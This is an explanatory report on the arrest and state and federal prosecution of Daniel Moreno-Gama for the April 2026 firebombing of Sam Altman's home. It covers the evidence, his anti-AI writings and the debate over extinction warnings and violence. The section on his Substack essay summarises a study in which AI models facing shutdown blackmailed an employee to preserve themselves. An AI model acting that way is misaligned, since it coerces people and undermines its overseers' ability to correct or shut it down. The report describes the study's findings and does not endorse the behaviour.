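# The arrest and prosecution of Daniel Moreno-Gama for the April 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home

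## The people, the company and the two courts

Early on April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI. It set fire to the top of a driveway gate and injured no one. The same morning, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters. Federal prosecutors and the San Francisco district attorney have each charged him over that morning's events, and the state charges include two counts of attempted murder. He has pleaded not guilty to the state charges and is presumed innocent. On July 8, a judge set his preliminary hearing for August 19, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). At a preliminary hearing, a judge decides whether the evidence is strong enough to send the state case to trial.

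### Altman, OpenAI and the accused

Altman helped found OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. He has been its chief executive since 2019, except for a few days in November 2023, when the board dismissed him and then reinstated him under pressure from staff and investors. The release of the company's chatbot, ChatGPT, in late 2022 made both him and OpenAI famous. In *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*, a report for the Associated Press, Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026) described him as one of Silicon Valley's leading voices on the possible benefits and harms of AI. They also noted that the attack came days after The New Yorker had published a long investigation that touched on concerns about him and his company. Neither name appears in the federal court papers, where the FBI refers to "Victim-1" and "Company-1", but Altman and OpenAI have both confirmed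 that they were the targets.

Brooke Jenkins, the San Francisco district attorney, has called the attack an attempt to kill Altman for his work on AI, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). The motive she alleges rests on the idea of extinction risk from AI, which is the possibility that advanced AI causes the death of all humans. People who worry about this risk usually argue that developers are on course to build systems more capable than any person, that nobody yet knows how to reliably give such systems the intended goals, and that people might be unable to stop a system pursuing the wrong ones.

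Researchers disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause human extinction, but the worry is not a fringe one. In 2023 Altman signed a one-sentence statement, organized by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, that ranked the risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Believing in the risk therefore doesn't distinguish Moreno-Gama from Altman, whom prosecutors accuse him of trying to kill. It also doesn't imply support for violence. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that has long warned about AI, condemned the attack on the day it happened.

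Most of the public information about Moreno-Gama's life comes from his lawyers and family, who have an interest in how he appears. His full name is Daniel Alejandro Moreno-Gama, and his home is in Spring, a suburb of Houston, which is why some official papers give Houston as his address. The Associated Press (2026) described him in May as working part-time at a pizzeria and attending community college. It is slightly uncertain whether he was still enrolled, since the FBI refers to his "former college" in Texas and his lawyer also used the past tense. Neighbors told Lozano and Oyekanmi that the owners of the family home were "very nice people" who were involved with their church.

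His lawyer, Diamond Ward, gave the fullest account at a bail hearing on May 12, which Courthouse News covered in *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*. She said he had no criminal history and was a normal 20-year-old until his mental health began to decline. She told the judge that his mother had moved to support him through the case and that churches in Texas and elsewhere also supported him. His parents had said in April that he had never been arrested before. There is some reason to believe the defense about his lack of a criminal record. The prosecutor at the hearing argued that Moreno-Gama was too dangerous to release, and a prior conviction would have greatly helped her argument, but in Courthouse News' account she attacked other parts of Ward's case and never mentioned one.

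### One morning, two prosecutions

The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced the federal case on April 13 in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026). Craig Missakian leads the office, and Alexis James, an assistant U.S. attorney, is prosecuting the case. The FBI investigated with the San Francisco police, and Matt Cobo, then acting head of the FBI's San Francisco office, has spoken publicly for the bureau. Jodi Linker, a federal public defender, represents Moreno-Gama in the federal case.

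San Francisco District Attorney Jenkins's office is prosecuting the state case and set out its charges in *Texas Man Charged with Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026). Assistant District Attorney Heather Trevisan argued for the prosecution at the bail hearing. San Francisco deputy public defenders Ward and Nuha Abusamra appeared for Moreno-Gama. Judge Kenneth Wine of the San Francisco Superior Court presided, as he had at the first state hearing in April.

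Only the state case includes attempted murder charges. Murder and attempted murder are ordinarily state crimes, and Congress has made them federal crimes only in particular settings, such as the killing of a federal official. An attack on a private citizen at home does not normally qualify. The federal prosecutors have instead charged Moreno-Gama with attempting to damage property connected with interstate commerce and possessing a weapon that was not federally registered.

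The state and federal cases rest on the same few hours. The Supreme Court has long held that a state and the federal government may each prosecute the same act, even though the Fifth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution forbids putting anyone "twice in jeopardy" for the same offense. The Court upheld that rule in *Gamble v. United States* (2019). Police in Mobile, Alabama, had found a handgun in the car of Terance Gamble, whose earlier robbery conviction barred him from having one. He pleaded guilty in state court, and federal prosecutors then charged him over the same gun.

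Gamble lost by seven votes to two. The majority reasoned that an "offense" is the breach of a particular law, and that every law belongs to the government (the "sovereign") that made it. A single act that breaks the laws of two sovereigns is therefore two offenses, and a person can be prosecuted for each. Justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Neil Gorsuch dissented separately. Part of their objection was that the federal and state governments both draw their authority from the same American people, and that facing prison twice for one act is little better for a defendant when different governments prosecute. The objection is reasonable, but the rule stands, and under it both cases against Moreno-Gama can go ahead.

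Section 656 of California's Penal Code, however, provides a defense that the Constitution does not. It applies to anyone whom a federal court has already convicted or acquitted for the same act. The defense mattered in the case of David DePape, who attacked Paul Pelosi, the husband of the politician Nancy Pelosi, with a hammer in San Francisco in 2022. Both the federal and state governments prosecuted DePape, and the federal jury convicted him first. Because of that verdict, the state trial judge dismissed the counts of attempted murder, elder abuse and assault in 2024. The state jury then convicted him on other charges.

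If Moreno-Gama's federal verdict came first, his lawyers could try the same argument against the attempted murder counts. Whether it worked would depend on how much a court thought the federal and state charges overlapped. He would have less protection if the state verdict came first. Justice Department policy discourages a federal trial after a state trial for the same conduct, unless a substantial federal interest remains unmet, but a defendant cannot enforce that policy in court.

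### From charge to verdict

The two cases pass through similar stages in a different order and on separate calendars.

| Stage | Federal case | California case | What prosecutors must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charges | FBI agent's complaint, April 13 | District attorney's charges, before the April 14 hearing | Probable cause |
| First appearance | May 1 | April 14 | Nothing about guilt |
| Plea | At arraignment, after an indictment | Not guilty, May 5 | Nothing |
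| Screening of the evidence | Grand jury indictment; preliminary hearing first set for May 12 | Preliminary hearing, set on July 8 for August 19 | Probable cause |
| Trial | Jury | Jury | Guilt beyond a reasonable doubt |

A criminal complaint, the sworn document that opens a federal case, only has to meet the low standard of probable cause, which means reasonable grounds to believe that someone committed a crime. In this case, *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026) rests on an affidavit, a written statement of facts sworn to be true, by FBI special agent Alexis Villalobos. Villalobos had been an agent since October 2023 and was working on domestic terrorism cases. The agent swore to the affidavit by telephone before Magistrate Judge Alex Tse. The defense has no role at that point, so nobody cross-examines the agent or offers another version of events.

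Villalobos warns in the affidavit's third paragraph that it contains only the facts the agent believed necessary for probable cause, and explains in the second that other people's statements appear "in sum and substance". The threat Moreno-Gama allegedly made at OpenAI's doors, to burn the building down and kill anyone inside, is therefore an agent's paraphrase of what security staff remembered. The affidavit also has significant omissions. Jenkins's office alleges that Moreno-Gama traveled from Texas with a gun, a knife and ammunition, but Villalobos mentions none of these. Villalobos also doesn't discuss his mental health, which has been central to the defense since his first day in court. The affidavit is good evidence of what the FBI was ready to swear to three days after the fire, but it is by design a one-sided account of the case.

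The press release that accompanied it requires even more care. Missakian's office stated as fact in the opening sentence that Moreno-Gama threw the Molotov cocktail. It mentioned the presumption of innocence only near the end, along with the reminder that a complaint "merely alleges" crimes.

To take a federal felony to trial, prosecutors need an indictment, a formal charge voted by a grand jury, unless the defendant gives up the right to one. A complaint is not enough. A federal grand jury has 16 to 23 members, and at least 12 must vote to indict. It meets in secret and hears the prosecution's evidence without a judge or defense lawyer in the room. The standard is again probable cause.

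A federal defendant who is in custody and has not been indicted is entitled to a preliminary hearing within 14 days of the first appearance, at which a judge checks whether there are grounds to keep holding him. If a grand jury indicts him first, the hearing is not held. Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson was following this timetable on May 1 when he scheduled a preliminary hearing for May 12, as Courthouse News reported in *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*. In a felony case, a federal defendant normally enters a plea only after indictment, at the arraignment, where the court reads the charges. The "not guilty" in news reports from May therefore refers only to the state case.

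Prosecutors can add charges in the meantime. In another firebombing case, the June 2025 attack on demonstrators in Boulder, Colorado, federal prosecutors began with a single hate crime count and the grand jury returned twelve. Newsday (2025) described such additions as routine. A later indictment of Moreno-Gama could therefore look quite different from the two-count complaint.

In California, a district attorney can file felony charges without a grand jury, and the defendant then enters a plea at an arraignment. Moreno-Gama's arraignment was due on April 14, but his lawyers wanted more time. Rodriguez (2026), in *Attorney says suspect in attack on OpenAI CEO's home*, described him keeping his gaze down and softly answering "yes" when Judge Wine asked whether he agreed to the delay. Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty three weeks later.

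The preliminary hearing follows the plea. It serves the same purpose as a grand jury, but takes place in open court before a judge, with the defense present. Prosecutors call witnesses, and the defense can question them. An experienced police officer may report what other people said, so the alleged victims often do not have to testify. California judges describe the test as whether a person of ordinary caution would hold a "strong suspicion" that the defendant is guilty. In 2025 a San Francisco judge sent a murder case on to a jury over the defense's objections, saying that preliminary hearings do not consider proof beyond a reasonable doubt, as the Davis Vanguard reported in *Judge Rules to Proceed with Murder Case against San Francisco Man* (2025).

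Preliminary hearings vary a lot in length. DePape's took one day and included emergency-call audio, police video and testimony from investigators, CBS News reported in *David DePape ordered to stand trial in violent assault of Paul Pelosi*. The hearing in the murder case against the singer D4vd took five days, according to ABC30 Fresno's *Judge rules singer D4vd must stand trial in killing* (2026). If the judge finds enough evidence, the prosecution files a new charging document and the defendant is arraigned again before trial.

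A defendant in custody has the right to a preliminary hearing within ten court days of the plea, but many give it up because their lawyers want time to prepare. Moreno-Gama's hearing had been scheduled for May 15, and ABC7 San Francisco reported that it was moved to August after he requested an extension.

Judges decide bail separately, under a different standard. When Judge Wine ordered Moreno-Gama held in May, he found "clear and convincing" evidence of danger to the public. That standard is much higher than probable cause, but his finding concerned what might happen if Moreno-Gama were released. It does not bind a jury on whether Moreno-Gama committed any of the crimes.

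The prosecution has to prove guilt only at trial, where it must convince all twelve jurors of every element of every count beyond a reasonable doubt. Attempted murder requires an intent to kill. At a preliminary hearing, a judge can let that count proceed on a reasonable inference from the video and the writings, even if another reading is also reasonable. But if jurors find two reasonable readings of the same evidence, and one doesn't include an intent to kill, they must acquit Moreno-Gama of attempted murder.

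## The morning of April 10, from the fire to the arrest

The most detailed public account of the morning is an affidavit by FBI agent Villalobos, who covers the events in six short paragraphs with still images from security cameras and leaves some large gaps. Police, prosecutors, OpenAI and Altman have filled a few of them, though their accounts don't always agree.

### The house and the headquarters

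Altman owned two neighboring houses in San Francisco's Russian Hill district. Villalobos alleges that Moreno-Gama threw a lit Molotov cocktail at them at about 3:37 a.m., setting fire to the top of one house's driveway gate. Cameras at the property recorded the throw. In its captions to the images, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California identifies Moreno-Gama as the person who approaches with the device, throws it and flees. San Francisco police said he left on foot.

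Little is documented about the next 83 minutes. OpenAI's headquarters is about three miles from the house, according to the Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), and Villalobos does not describe how Moreno-Gama got there. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* said that he drove and cited the complaint, but the complaint contains nothing about a car. He may well have had one. At the bail hearing in May, Trevisan, the prosecutor, said that Moreno-Gama had planned for weeks to rent a car and drive from Texas, Courthouse News reported. But most adults can walk three miles in about an hour, so the times alone don't show whether he drove.

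Villalobos alleges that Moreno-Gama reached the headquarters, on Third Street, at about 5:00 a.m. According to the agent's captions, camera footage shows him taking kerosene out of his backpack, carrying a chair to the glass doors, hitting them with it, and holding the kerosene as security staff approach. The staff reported that he threatened to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Villalobos doesn't mention a sound recording of the threat.

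The San Francisco District Attorney's office alleges that he was trying to break in and that security stopped him. Villalobos goes further and describes an attempt to set fire to the headquarters. Neither alleges that he poured kerosene or lit anything there. The alleged attempt consists of what he did to the doors, what he was carrying and what he said.

The guards had noticed the jug before the police arrived. Pena (2026), in *20-year-old arrested after throwing Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's San Francisco home*, quoted a recording in which a dispatcher told officers that security could see a man with a jug and "claims there's kerosene in it". The quoted words do not make clear whether the man or the guards had identified the liquid. In an affidavit sworn soon after the arrest, Villalobos calls it kerosene without mentioning a laboratory test.

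Police officers arrested Moreno-Gama at the building. Villalobos lists what they recovered from him:

- incendiary devices
- a jug of kerosene
- a blue lighter
- the document, a three-part text against AI

The agent doesn't say how many devices there were or whether they were ready to use. Luke Martin, the police department's deputy chief of investigations, also said that Moreno-Gama had additional incendiary devices with him, according to ABC News' *Man charged with attempted murder after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail* (2026). The district attorney didn't say in the announcement where the gun, knife and ammunition that Moreno-Gama allegedly brought from Texas were when police arrested him.

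Police vehicles were still outside the headquarters at 9:30 a.m., witnesses told Mission Local (2026). The county jail booked Moreno-Gama at about 1 p.m.

### The first statements and the conflicting times

San Francisco police responded to a request for a fire investigation at about 4:12 a.m. and learned at the scene that "an unknown male subject" had thrown an incendiary device at a home, according to a statement they posted on X that day, which Engadget's *A man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house* reported. They broadcast a physical description of him to all officers. Less than an hour later, a man matching that description was threatening to burn down OpenAI's headquarters, KQED's *Man Threw Molotov at Sam Altman's Home* reported. Police said the officers who went there recognized him as the earlier suspect and detained him immediately.

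OpenAI confirmed the attack publicly the same day, and its corporate security team sent employees a message, which Wired obtained. The team wrote that the device was thrown at about 3:45 a.m. and "landed nearby and extinguished". Futurism's *Under Siege* quoted a later passage, which said that security had contacted a person matching the suspect's description outside the headquarters. This suggests that OpenAI's guards may have connected the two incidents before the police arrived, although the team could also have made the connection afterwards.

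The motive was much less clear at first. Pena reported that people briefed on the investigation told ABC News the possibilities included a mental health incident, a disgruntled current or former employee, and domestic terrorism.

Published accounts differ by about half an hour on when the Molotov cocktail was thrown. The district attorney's office put it at 3:30 a.m. Altman put it at 3:45 a.m. in a blog post that afternoon, quoted in TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*. The Associated Press and ABC News put it at about 4 a.m.

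The affidavit's time of 3:37 is probably the best of these. It is the most precise, and it likely comes from the clock on the house's video, which the agent had access to. Camera clocks can be a few minutes off, however, and Villalobos writes "approximately". The district attorney's 3:30 looks like a rounded version of the same time. The reports of 4 a.m. probably reflect the emergency response, because police and firefighters received the call just before then, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Home of Sam Altman, CEO of OpenAI, hit with Molotov cocktail*.

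The phrase "less than an hour" also seems to be measured from the police response at the house. Moreno-Gama allegedly arrived at the headquarters about 48 minutes after that response, but the throw had come 35 minutes before it, so the full interval was about 83 minutes. Together, "about 4 a.m." and "less than an hour later" suggest that he went more or less directly from the house to the headquarters. On the FBI's times, he had long enough to stop somewhere on the way, and Villalobos doesn't account for the interval.

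| Time | Event | Source of the time |
|---|---|---|
| About 3:37 a.m. | Someone throws the device at Altman's property | Villalobos |
| Just before 4:00 a.m. | Police and firefighters receive the call | FOX 10 Phoenix |
| About 4:12 a.m. | Police respond to the house | Police statement, in KQED |
| About 5:00 a.m. | Moreno-Gama allegedly arrives at the headquarters | Villalobos |
| Just after 5:00 a.m. | Police respond to the headquarters | Mission Local |
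| About 1:00 p.m. | The jail books Moreno-Gama | Mission Local |

Accounts also differ on where the device went. According to the Associated Press, stills in the complaint show it landing on top of a metal gate and starting a small fire, which fits the affidavit. ABC7 San Francisco reported in July that prosecutors accused Moreno-Gama of throwing it over a fence, and that surveillance video allegedly showed this. Altman wrote that it "bounced off the house".

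These descriptions could all fit a single throw. A device might clip the top of a gate, leave burning fuel there and carry on into the wall of the house. The stills are the closest published evidence, and they support the part about the gate, but they can't establish the whole path, though the full video might. The path matters because the attempted murder charges depend on what Moreno-Gama intended, and someone who aims at a gate may have a different purpose from someone who aims at a house.

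### Linking the two scenes

Police arrested Moreno-Gama at the headquarters, so there is little doubt that he was there. To hold him responsible for the fire as well, prosecutors need to show that he was the person at Altman's gate an hour and a half earlier.

Villalobos addresses this by placing a still from each location side by side and writing, in one sentence, that the footage "confirmed" that Moreno-Gama "appeared to be the offender" at both. "Appeared" is more accurate, since the agent doesn't mention facial recognition software, a height estimate or any footage of the journey between them. The comparison seems to rest on the person looking the same in both images, which is enough for a complaint but would be examined much more closely at a trial.

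Officers had also recognized him at the headquarters, but this may not be independent evidence. Mission Local obtained a photo of the suspect that the police department had emailed to all its officers that morning, and reported that officers recognized him from it. If so, their recognition depended on an image too, and a jury shouldn't count it as a second eyewitness account of the throw. Mission Local also reported that the arrest came "a couple hours" after the email, which is hard to reconcile with the 83 minutes between the throw and his alleged arrival at the headquarters.

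Descriptions of his clothes differ. Mission Local described the man in the emailed photo as wearing a light-colored hoodie and sweatpants, standing in front of a white SUV and holding what looked like a bottle. The Associated Press described a dark hoodie and dark pants in the FBI's stills from the house, and the dispatcher told officers that the man at the headquarters was in "all black clothing". Infrared may explain the difference, since many security cameras switch to it at night and it can make dark fabric look pale. The defense could still ask about the difference at trial.

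It would probably not succeed with that alone, because other evidence also links the man at the headquarters to the fire. Police say he was carrying more incendiary devices and a document in which he claimed to have killed or tried to kill Altman. It would be a remarkable coincidence if somebody else had firebombed Altman's gate that morning. FOX 10 Phoenix also reported that police recovered evidence of an incendiary device at the house. Investigators could compare it with the devices from the headquarters, although Villalobos doesn't mention such a comparison.

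Ward, speaking for the defense, has told reporters that Moreno-Gama's "actions" seem to have come from an acute mental health crisis and that prosecutors have overcharged him. The defense has not made the attacker's identity its main public argument, but prosecutors must still prove that Moreno-Gama threw the device.

The footage can show the throw, the escape and the blows to the glass doors, but it can't directly show whether the thrower wanted to kill someone, believed that anyone was inside or was suffering from psychosis at the time. Jurors would have to infer those things from his conduct, his writings, what he told the guards and any medical evidence.

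### The damage and who was there

The fire did little harm. OpenAI's security team told employees that there was "only minimal damage", and Ward said that there "appears to be some damage to a gate", according to KTVU's *Man accused of Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman held*. The district attorney's charges are consistent with this, since they include arson of the gate but only attempted arson otherwise. In their announcements, neither prosecuting office alleged that the house itself burned or gave a cost for the damage. Villalobos alleges that Moreno-Gama struck the headquarters doors but doesn't say that the glass broke. Police reported no injuries at either place.

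Accounts differ on how the fire went out. FOX 10 Phoenix reported that, according to investigators, it had "self-extinguished" by the time officers arrived. *Molotov cocktail thrown at Sam Altman's home, man arrested* (Dockery and Camino Gonzalez, 2026) cites a San Francisco Chronicle report that security guards at the property put it out before firefighters got there. The guards were in a better position to know, since the officers arrived after the flames had gone. If the fire burned out on a metal gate without help, it was probably less likely to reach the house than if guards had to fight it. Trevisan told the judge in May that it was "frankly luck" that Moreno-Gama had not injured or killed anyone.

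Jenkins said that a security guard was at the property, and the second count of attempted murder concerns that guard. The Chronicle's account implies that there was more than one. Villalobos doesn't mention anybody at either house.

Officials did not state in the affidavit or in either prosecuting office's written announcement that Altman was at home. The district attorney's office came closest when it alleged that Moreno-Gama threw the device at an hour when "his target would be sleeping and most vulnerable", but that allegation is about the choice of time and could be true even if Altman was away. FOX 10 Phoenix reported early on that it was unclear whether he was there.

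Altman's own description of the throw doesn't establish where he was either. He gave the time and wrote that the device had hit the house and that no one got hurt. His post included a photo of his husband and their toddler, whom the affidavit and the announcements don't mention. Villalobos doesn't specify which of the two neighboring houses the family lived in, so the burning gate could have been theirs or the one next door.

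## The document he carried and his earlier writing about AI

The document that police say they took from Moreno-Gama at OpenAI's headquarters is probably the most direct evidence of what he wanted. No full copy appears to be public. Villalobos quotes two titles, the heading of a letter, a short phrase and two sentences, one of them cut off, and summarizes the rest in a few lines. News reports have mostly repeated the same fragments, so they don't independently confirm what the document says.

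### The three parts

The first part is titled "Your Last Warning", and Moreno-Gama's name follows the title. According to Villalobos, Moreno-Gama wrote in it that he "killed /attempted to kill" Altman. He also wrote that if he was going to "advocate for others to kill and commit crimes", he had to "lead by example" to show that he was sincere. The same part lists names and addresses, apparently those of investors and of AI companies' chief executives and board members.

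He very likely wrote "killed /attempted to kill" before the attack, or at least before he learned its result, since the phrase leaves the outcome open. It therefore isn't a confession in the usual sense of an account of something already done. That doesn't help the defense much, because on either reading he says that he tried to kill, and written evidence of an intent to kill is rarely this direct.

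The document is only evidence of what he intended when he wrote it, and Villalobos doesn't say when that was. People sometimes write about killing and then do something less serious, because they lose their nerve or never fully meant it. Jurors would have to weigh the document against the attack.

Much of the press calls the names and addresses a target list. Villalobos doesn't use that term, but it is a reasonable inference because the list appears in the same part of the document as the sentence about advocating killing. It's less clear whether Moreno-Gama meant to go to the addresses himself or hoped that other people would, though the phrase about leading by example suggests the latter. Villalobos doesn't say whether the addresses were correct, or whether they were homes or offices.

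The affidavit describes the second part, "Some more words on the matter of our impending extinction", in one sentence, which says that he discussed the "purported risk" of AI to humanity. This part is mainly useful as evidence of motive. Prosecutors don't have to prove a motive for attempted murder, but a jury will want to know why a 20-year-old from Texas would attack a stranger in San Francisco. The First Amendment protects his right to hold and publish such beliefs, but the Supreme Court held in *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993) that prosecutors may use a defendant's speech to prove motive or intent.

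The third part is a letter addressed to Altman "if you make it". Moreno-Gama wrote that if Altman survived "by some miracle", he would take it as "a sign from the divine to redeem yourself". The word "miracle" suggests that he expected Altman to die, so this letter is nearly as damaging as the first part. But he also thought survival likely enough to write a letter for it. His lawyers may present the reference to a divine sign as a symptom of psychosis, though many mentally healthy people also talk that way.

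All of this assumes that he wrote the document. Villalobos says only that he "apparently authored" it, but the evidence looks strong. The document bore his name, police found it on him, and he seems to have emailed it.

### The email to his former college

Villalobos alleges that Moreno-Gama "appears to have sent a similar version" to people at his former college in Texas on April 10. The agent doesn't say who received it, why he chose them or what time he sent it.

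When he sent the email could matter a lot. Police arrested him soon after 5 a.m., so he must have sent it before then unless he had scheduled it. If he sent it before 3:37 a.m., he had announced the killing of Altman, or an attempt at it, before throwing anything, which would be hard to reconcile with a sudden impulse. If he sent it after the throw, it would account for some of the 83 minutes before he allegedly reached OpenAI and would show that he stood by the text after seeing the fire. The date alone can't settle whether he sent it before or after the throw. By Texas time, April 10 began at 10 p.m. on April 9 in San Francisco.

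"Similar" also implies that the two versions differed. Investigators could check whether the emailed text included the list, the letter and the phrase with the slash. If he had changed that phrase after the throw, the change would show what he believed he had done. Records from the email account would also help prove authorship, although someone else could in principle have used the account.

### Where the press release goes further

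The U.S. Attorney's Office described the document more strongly in its press release than Villalobos did in his affidavit, sworn the same day. The release says that Moreno-Gama "requested others to join his movement", but Villalobos does not mention such a request. The closest passage in the affidavit is the sentence about advocating for others to kill, which refers to advocacy without specifying what Moreno-Gama wanted anyone to do.

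The press office made smaller changes too. It wrote that he "admitted to attempting to kill" Altman, as if describing a past event, but the original phrase was written to cover two outcomes. It wrote that he advocated killing AI executives and their investors, but the quoted sentence doesn't say whom others should kill. It also dropped the agent's "appears" from the claim about the email.

Nobody outside the case can check the prosecutors' claim about a movement until the text of the document is released, perhaps at the preliminary hearing. The prosecutors may well be right on every point, since they presumably had the whole document and the affidavit is selective. The claim could be important because an appeal for followers would support the argument that he wanted to change public policy through fear, which bears on whether the attack counts as domestic terrorism.

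### What he wrote and said before April

Moreno-Gama had already written about extinction risk from AI in *AI Existential Risk*, an essay he posted on Substack and edited in February (Moreno-Gama, 2026). He based his argument on what he called two pillars, the first of which was the speed of progress. He cited data from the research group Epoch AI indicating that the rate of improvement on standard tests had roughly doubled since April 2024. He expected AI systems to take over AI research soon, with each generation building a smarter one more quickly. The mathematician I. J. Good described this process in the 1960s as an intelligence explosion.

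His second argument concerned the problem of giving AI the intended goals. He relied mainly on *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study by the AI company Anthropic that put models in a fictional company where an employee planned to shut them down. He wrote that the models blackmailed the employee at rates from 79% to 96%, and that telling them not to endanger people reduced the blackmail but did not end it. He concluded that human extinction from AI was "nearly certain".

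That is a large inference from tests in a fictional office, and it goes well beyond the views of many of the people he cited. He quoted Anthropic's chief executive, for example, as putting the chance of things going very badly at 25%. Otherwise, the essay's argument and program are fairly ordinary. He wanted a halt to new data centers, an end to AI research, a deal with China and treaties like those on nuclear weapons. He told readers to spread information, campaign and protest. He also attacked the character of AI executives and called doing nothing "akin to suicide", but he did not call for violence. Newell Street, in *On AI Doom*, mentioned a second Substack piece by Moreno-Gama, "Eulogy for Man".

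His posts on Discord, a chat platform, were shorter and angrier. eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could ‘Lead to Human Extinction’* reported that he used the name "Butlerian Jihadist", after the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels, and called the direction of AI "a race to the grave". Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI* for Fortune, reported that he wrote on December 3, 2025: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." In his essay, under a heading about what acting would look like, he used the same verb to mean treaties and protests, though after the attack the post reads like a threat.

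Around the turn of the year, he asked on the forum of Stop AI, a protest group, whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Reporters for the podcast *The Last Invention* noticed the question. When one of them messaged him privately, he said he was interested in "Luigi-ing some tech CEOs", according to Longview Investigations, which produces the podcast. He was referring to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors charged with murdering the chief executive of the health insurer UnitedHealthcare.

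Andy Mills, the host of The Last Invention, interviewed Moreno-Gama in late January and released an edited recording after the arrest as *Sam Altman’s Attacker, In His Own Words* (2026). Moreno-Gama said that nobody should take the Luigi remark too literally and that "we need to exhaust all our peaceful means first". When Mills asked whether people should stop extinction by whatever means necessary, Moreno-Gama paused and said "no comment". Asked whether it would be wise for someone to kill Altman, he said no, because one person would not make much difference and it was "not practical".

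The prosecution and the defense could both use that answer. He rejected killing Altman about ten weeks before the attack, which fits the defense's account of a young man whose mind then deteriorated. But his reasons were practical, and someone who thinks a killing would achieve too little may change his mind if he comes to think it would inspire others. He had already shown some interest in that possibility, telling Mills that he disagreed with what Mangione did but found it "interesting" that many people could excuse it. Mills thought he seemed "earnest" and "cogent", but that was a journalist's impression from one remote conversation, not a diagnosis.

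His lawyer, Ward, said in May that he had been "publicly advocating for peaceful measures" against the danger of AI, Newsday (2026) reported. That is a mostly accurate description of his public writing, and the essay and most of the interview support it. But it doesn't cover the private message about tech executives, and it is very hard to reconcile with a document in which he allegedly wrote about advocating for others to kill. Ward also said his actions did not come from "any desire to harm", which directly conflicts with the document unless she can show that illness explains what he wrote. In July she accused the district attorney of a "false narrative" and of oversimplifying the facts, according to ABC7 San Francisco, but her quoted remarks did not address the document.

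### The campaign groups

He used the forums of two groups, PauseAI and Stop AI. PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, campaigns for a halt to the development of the most advanced AI and rejects illegal protest. Stop AI was started in 2024 by two people who had been involved in PauseAI. Holly Elmore, who leads the separate organization PauseAI US, told Goldman that she threw them out because they wanted to break the law through civil disobedience.

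According to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), he had joined the group's public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators found one ambiguous and warned him. He had no role in the group, attended none of its events and received no support from it. After the attack the group banned him, and a moderator began deleting his messages, as is usual after a ban, but stopped when colleagues realized that investigators might need them. The group has an obvious interest in minimizing the connection, but its account is specific, and any serious error could be found by checking the messages.

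Stop AI said he introduced himself on its forum, asked his question about violence, got a firm "yes" and never posted again. The group described itself as committed to nonviolence, but in November 2025 OpenAI told staff at its offices to shelter in place after callers told police that one of Stop AI's founders was threatening to murder people there. According to Stop AI's account, reported in Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, a senior member had renounced nonviolence and assaulted a colleague who stopped him from trying to buy weapons. Stop AI has since said it removed both founders in 2025. Neither group has reported any contact between the founders and Moreno-Gama.

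### Do warnings of extinction encourage violence?

Within days, critics of these groups were blaming the warnings. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, told Goldman that "young, anxious followers, looking for purpose" can become radicalized by apocalyptic claims even if nobody calls for violence. The investor Garry Tan went further in *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, calling the attack "the predictable endpoint of an ideology". He also called Moreno-Gama a PauseAI member, which PauseAI denies. Duffy's CNN report *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* quotes Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, as saying more mildly that some critics' ideas "do have consequences".

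The argument is that if a few people are about to cause everyone's death, stopping them by force looks like self-defense, and some listener will eventually act on that. The case offers some support for this. Moreno-Gama told Mills that he was persuaded by online videos of people such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has argued for decades that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, and that he never heard a good answer to their arguments.

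Campaigners reply that violence is wrong whatever the stakes, and that it can't work. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks AI may well kill everyone, starts *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* from the premise that there are no exceptions, and says violence would be immoral even if it worked. Yudkowsky (2026) argues in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that other people would replace any executive or researcher, and that other companies would buy the chips of any company that closed. In his view, stopping 5% of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death rather than save 5% of humanity. He argues that only a ban enforced everywhere could help, and that attacks lose the public sympathy such a ban needs. He compares violence to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which doesn't work however desperate the parent is.

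Yudkowsky does support force by governments, including air strikes on data centers that defy an international ban, and his critics often treat this as a call for violence. He answers that people can avoid a law's penalties by learning what it requires, but they can't predict or avoid a stranger with a firebomb. That seems right to me, and most people already draw this distinction between police and vigilantes, though a reader who notices only the urgency of his writing may not remember it.

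The claim that violence always backfires is less secure than the moral argument against it. *You can't trust violence*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a campaigner who had warned AI companies about the missing Stop AI founder, cites research that nonviolent movements succeed more often. But it notes that this research covers campaigns for independence or regime change, which are quite different from a campaign to regulate an industry. Doug McAdam, a Stanford sociologist, told Duffy that radical outbursts can make a movement's moderates look more credible. If he is right, the case against violence depends more on the moral argument.

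It's also hard to tell from one case what effect the warnings had. Mowshowitz pointed out that nobody knows how much PauseAI's rhetoric influenced Moreno-Gama and how much he sought out the group because of what he already believed. Vast numbers of people have heard the same warnings without attacking anyone. The warnings may still have contributed, since a message that moves even one listener in a million to violence can produce an attacker, but the same is true of warnings about climate change or abortion.

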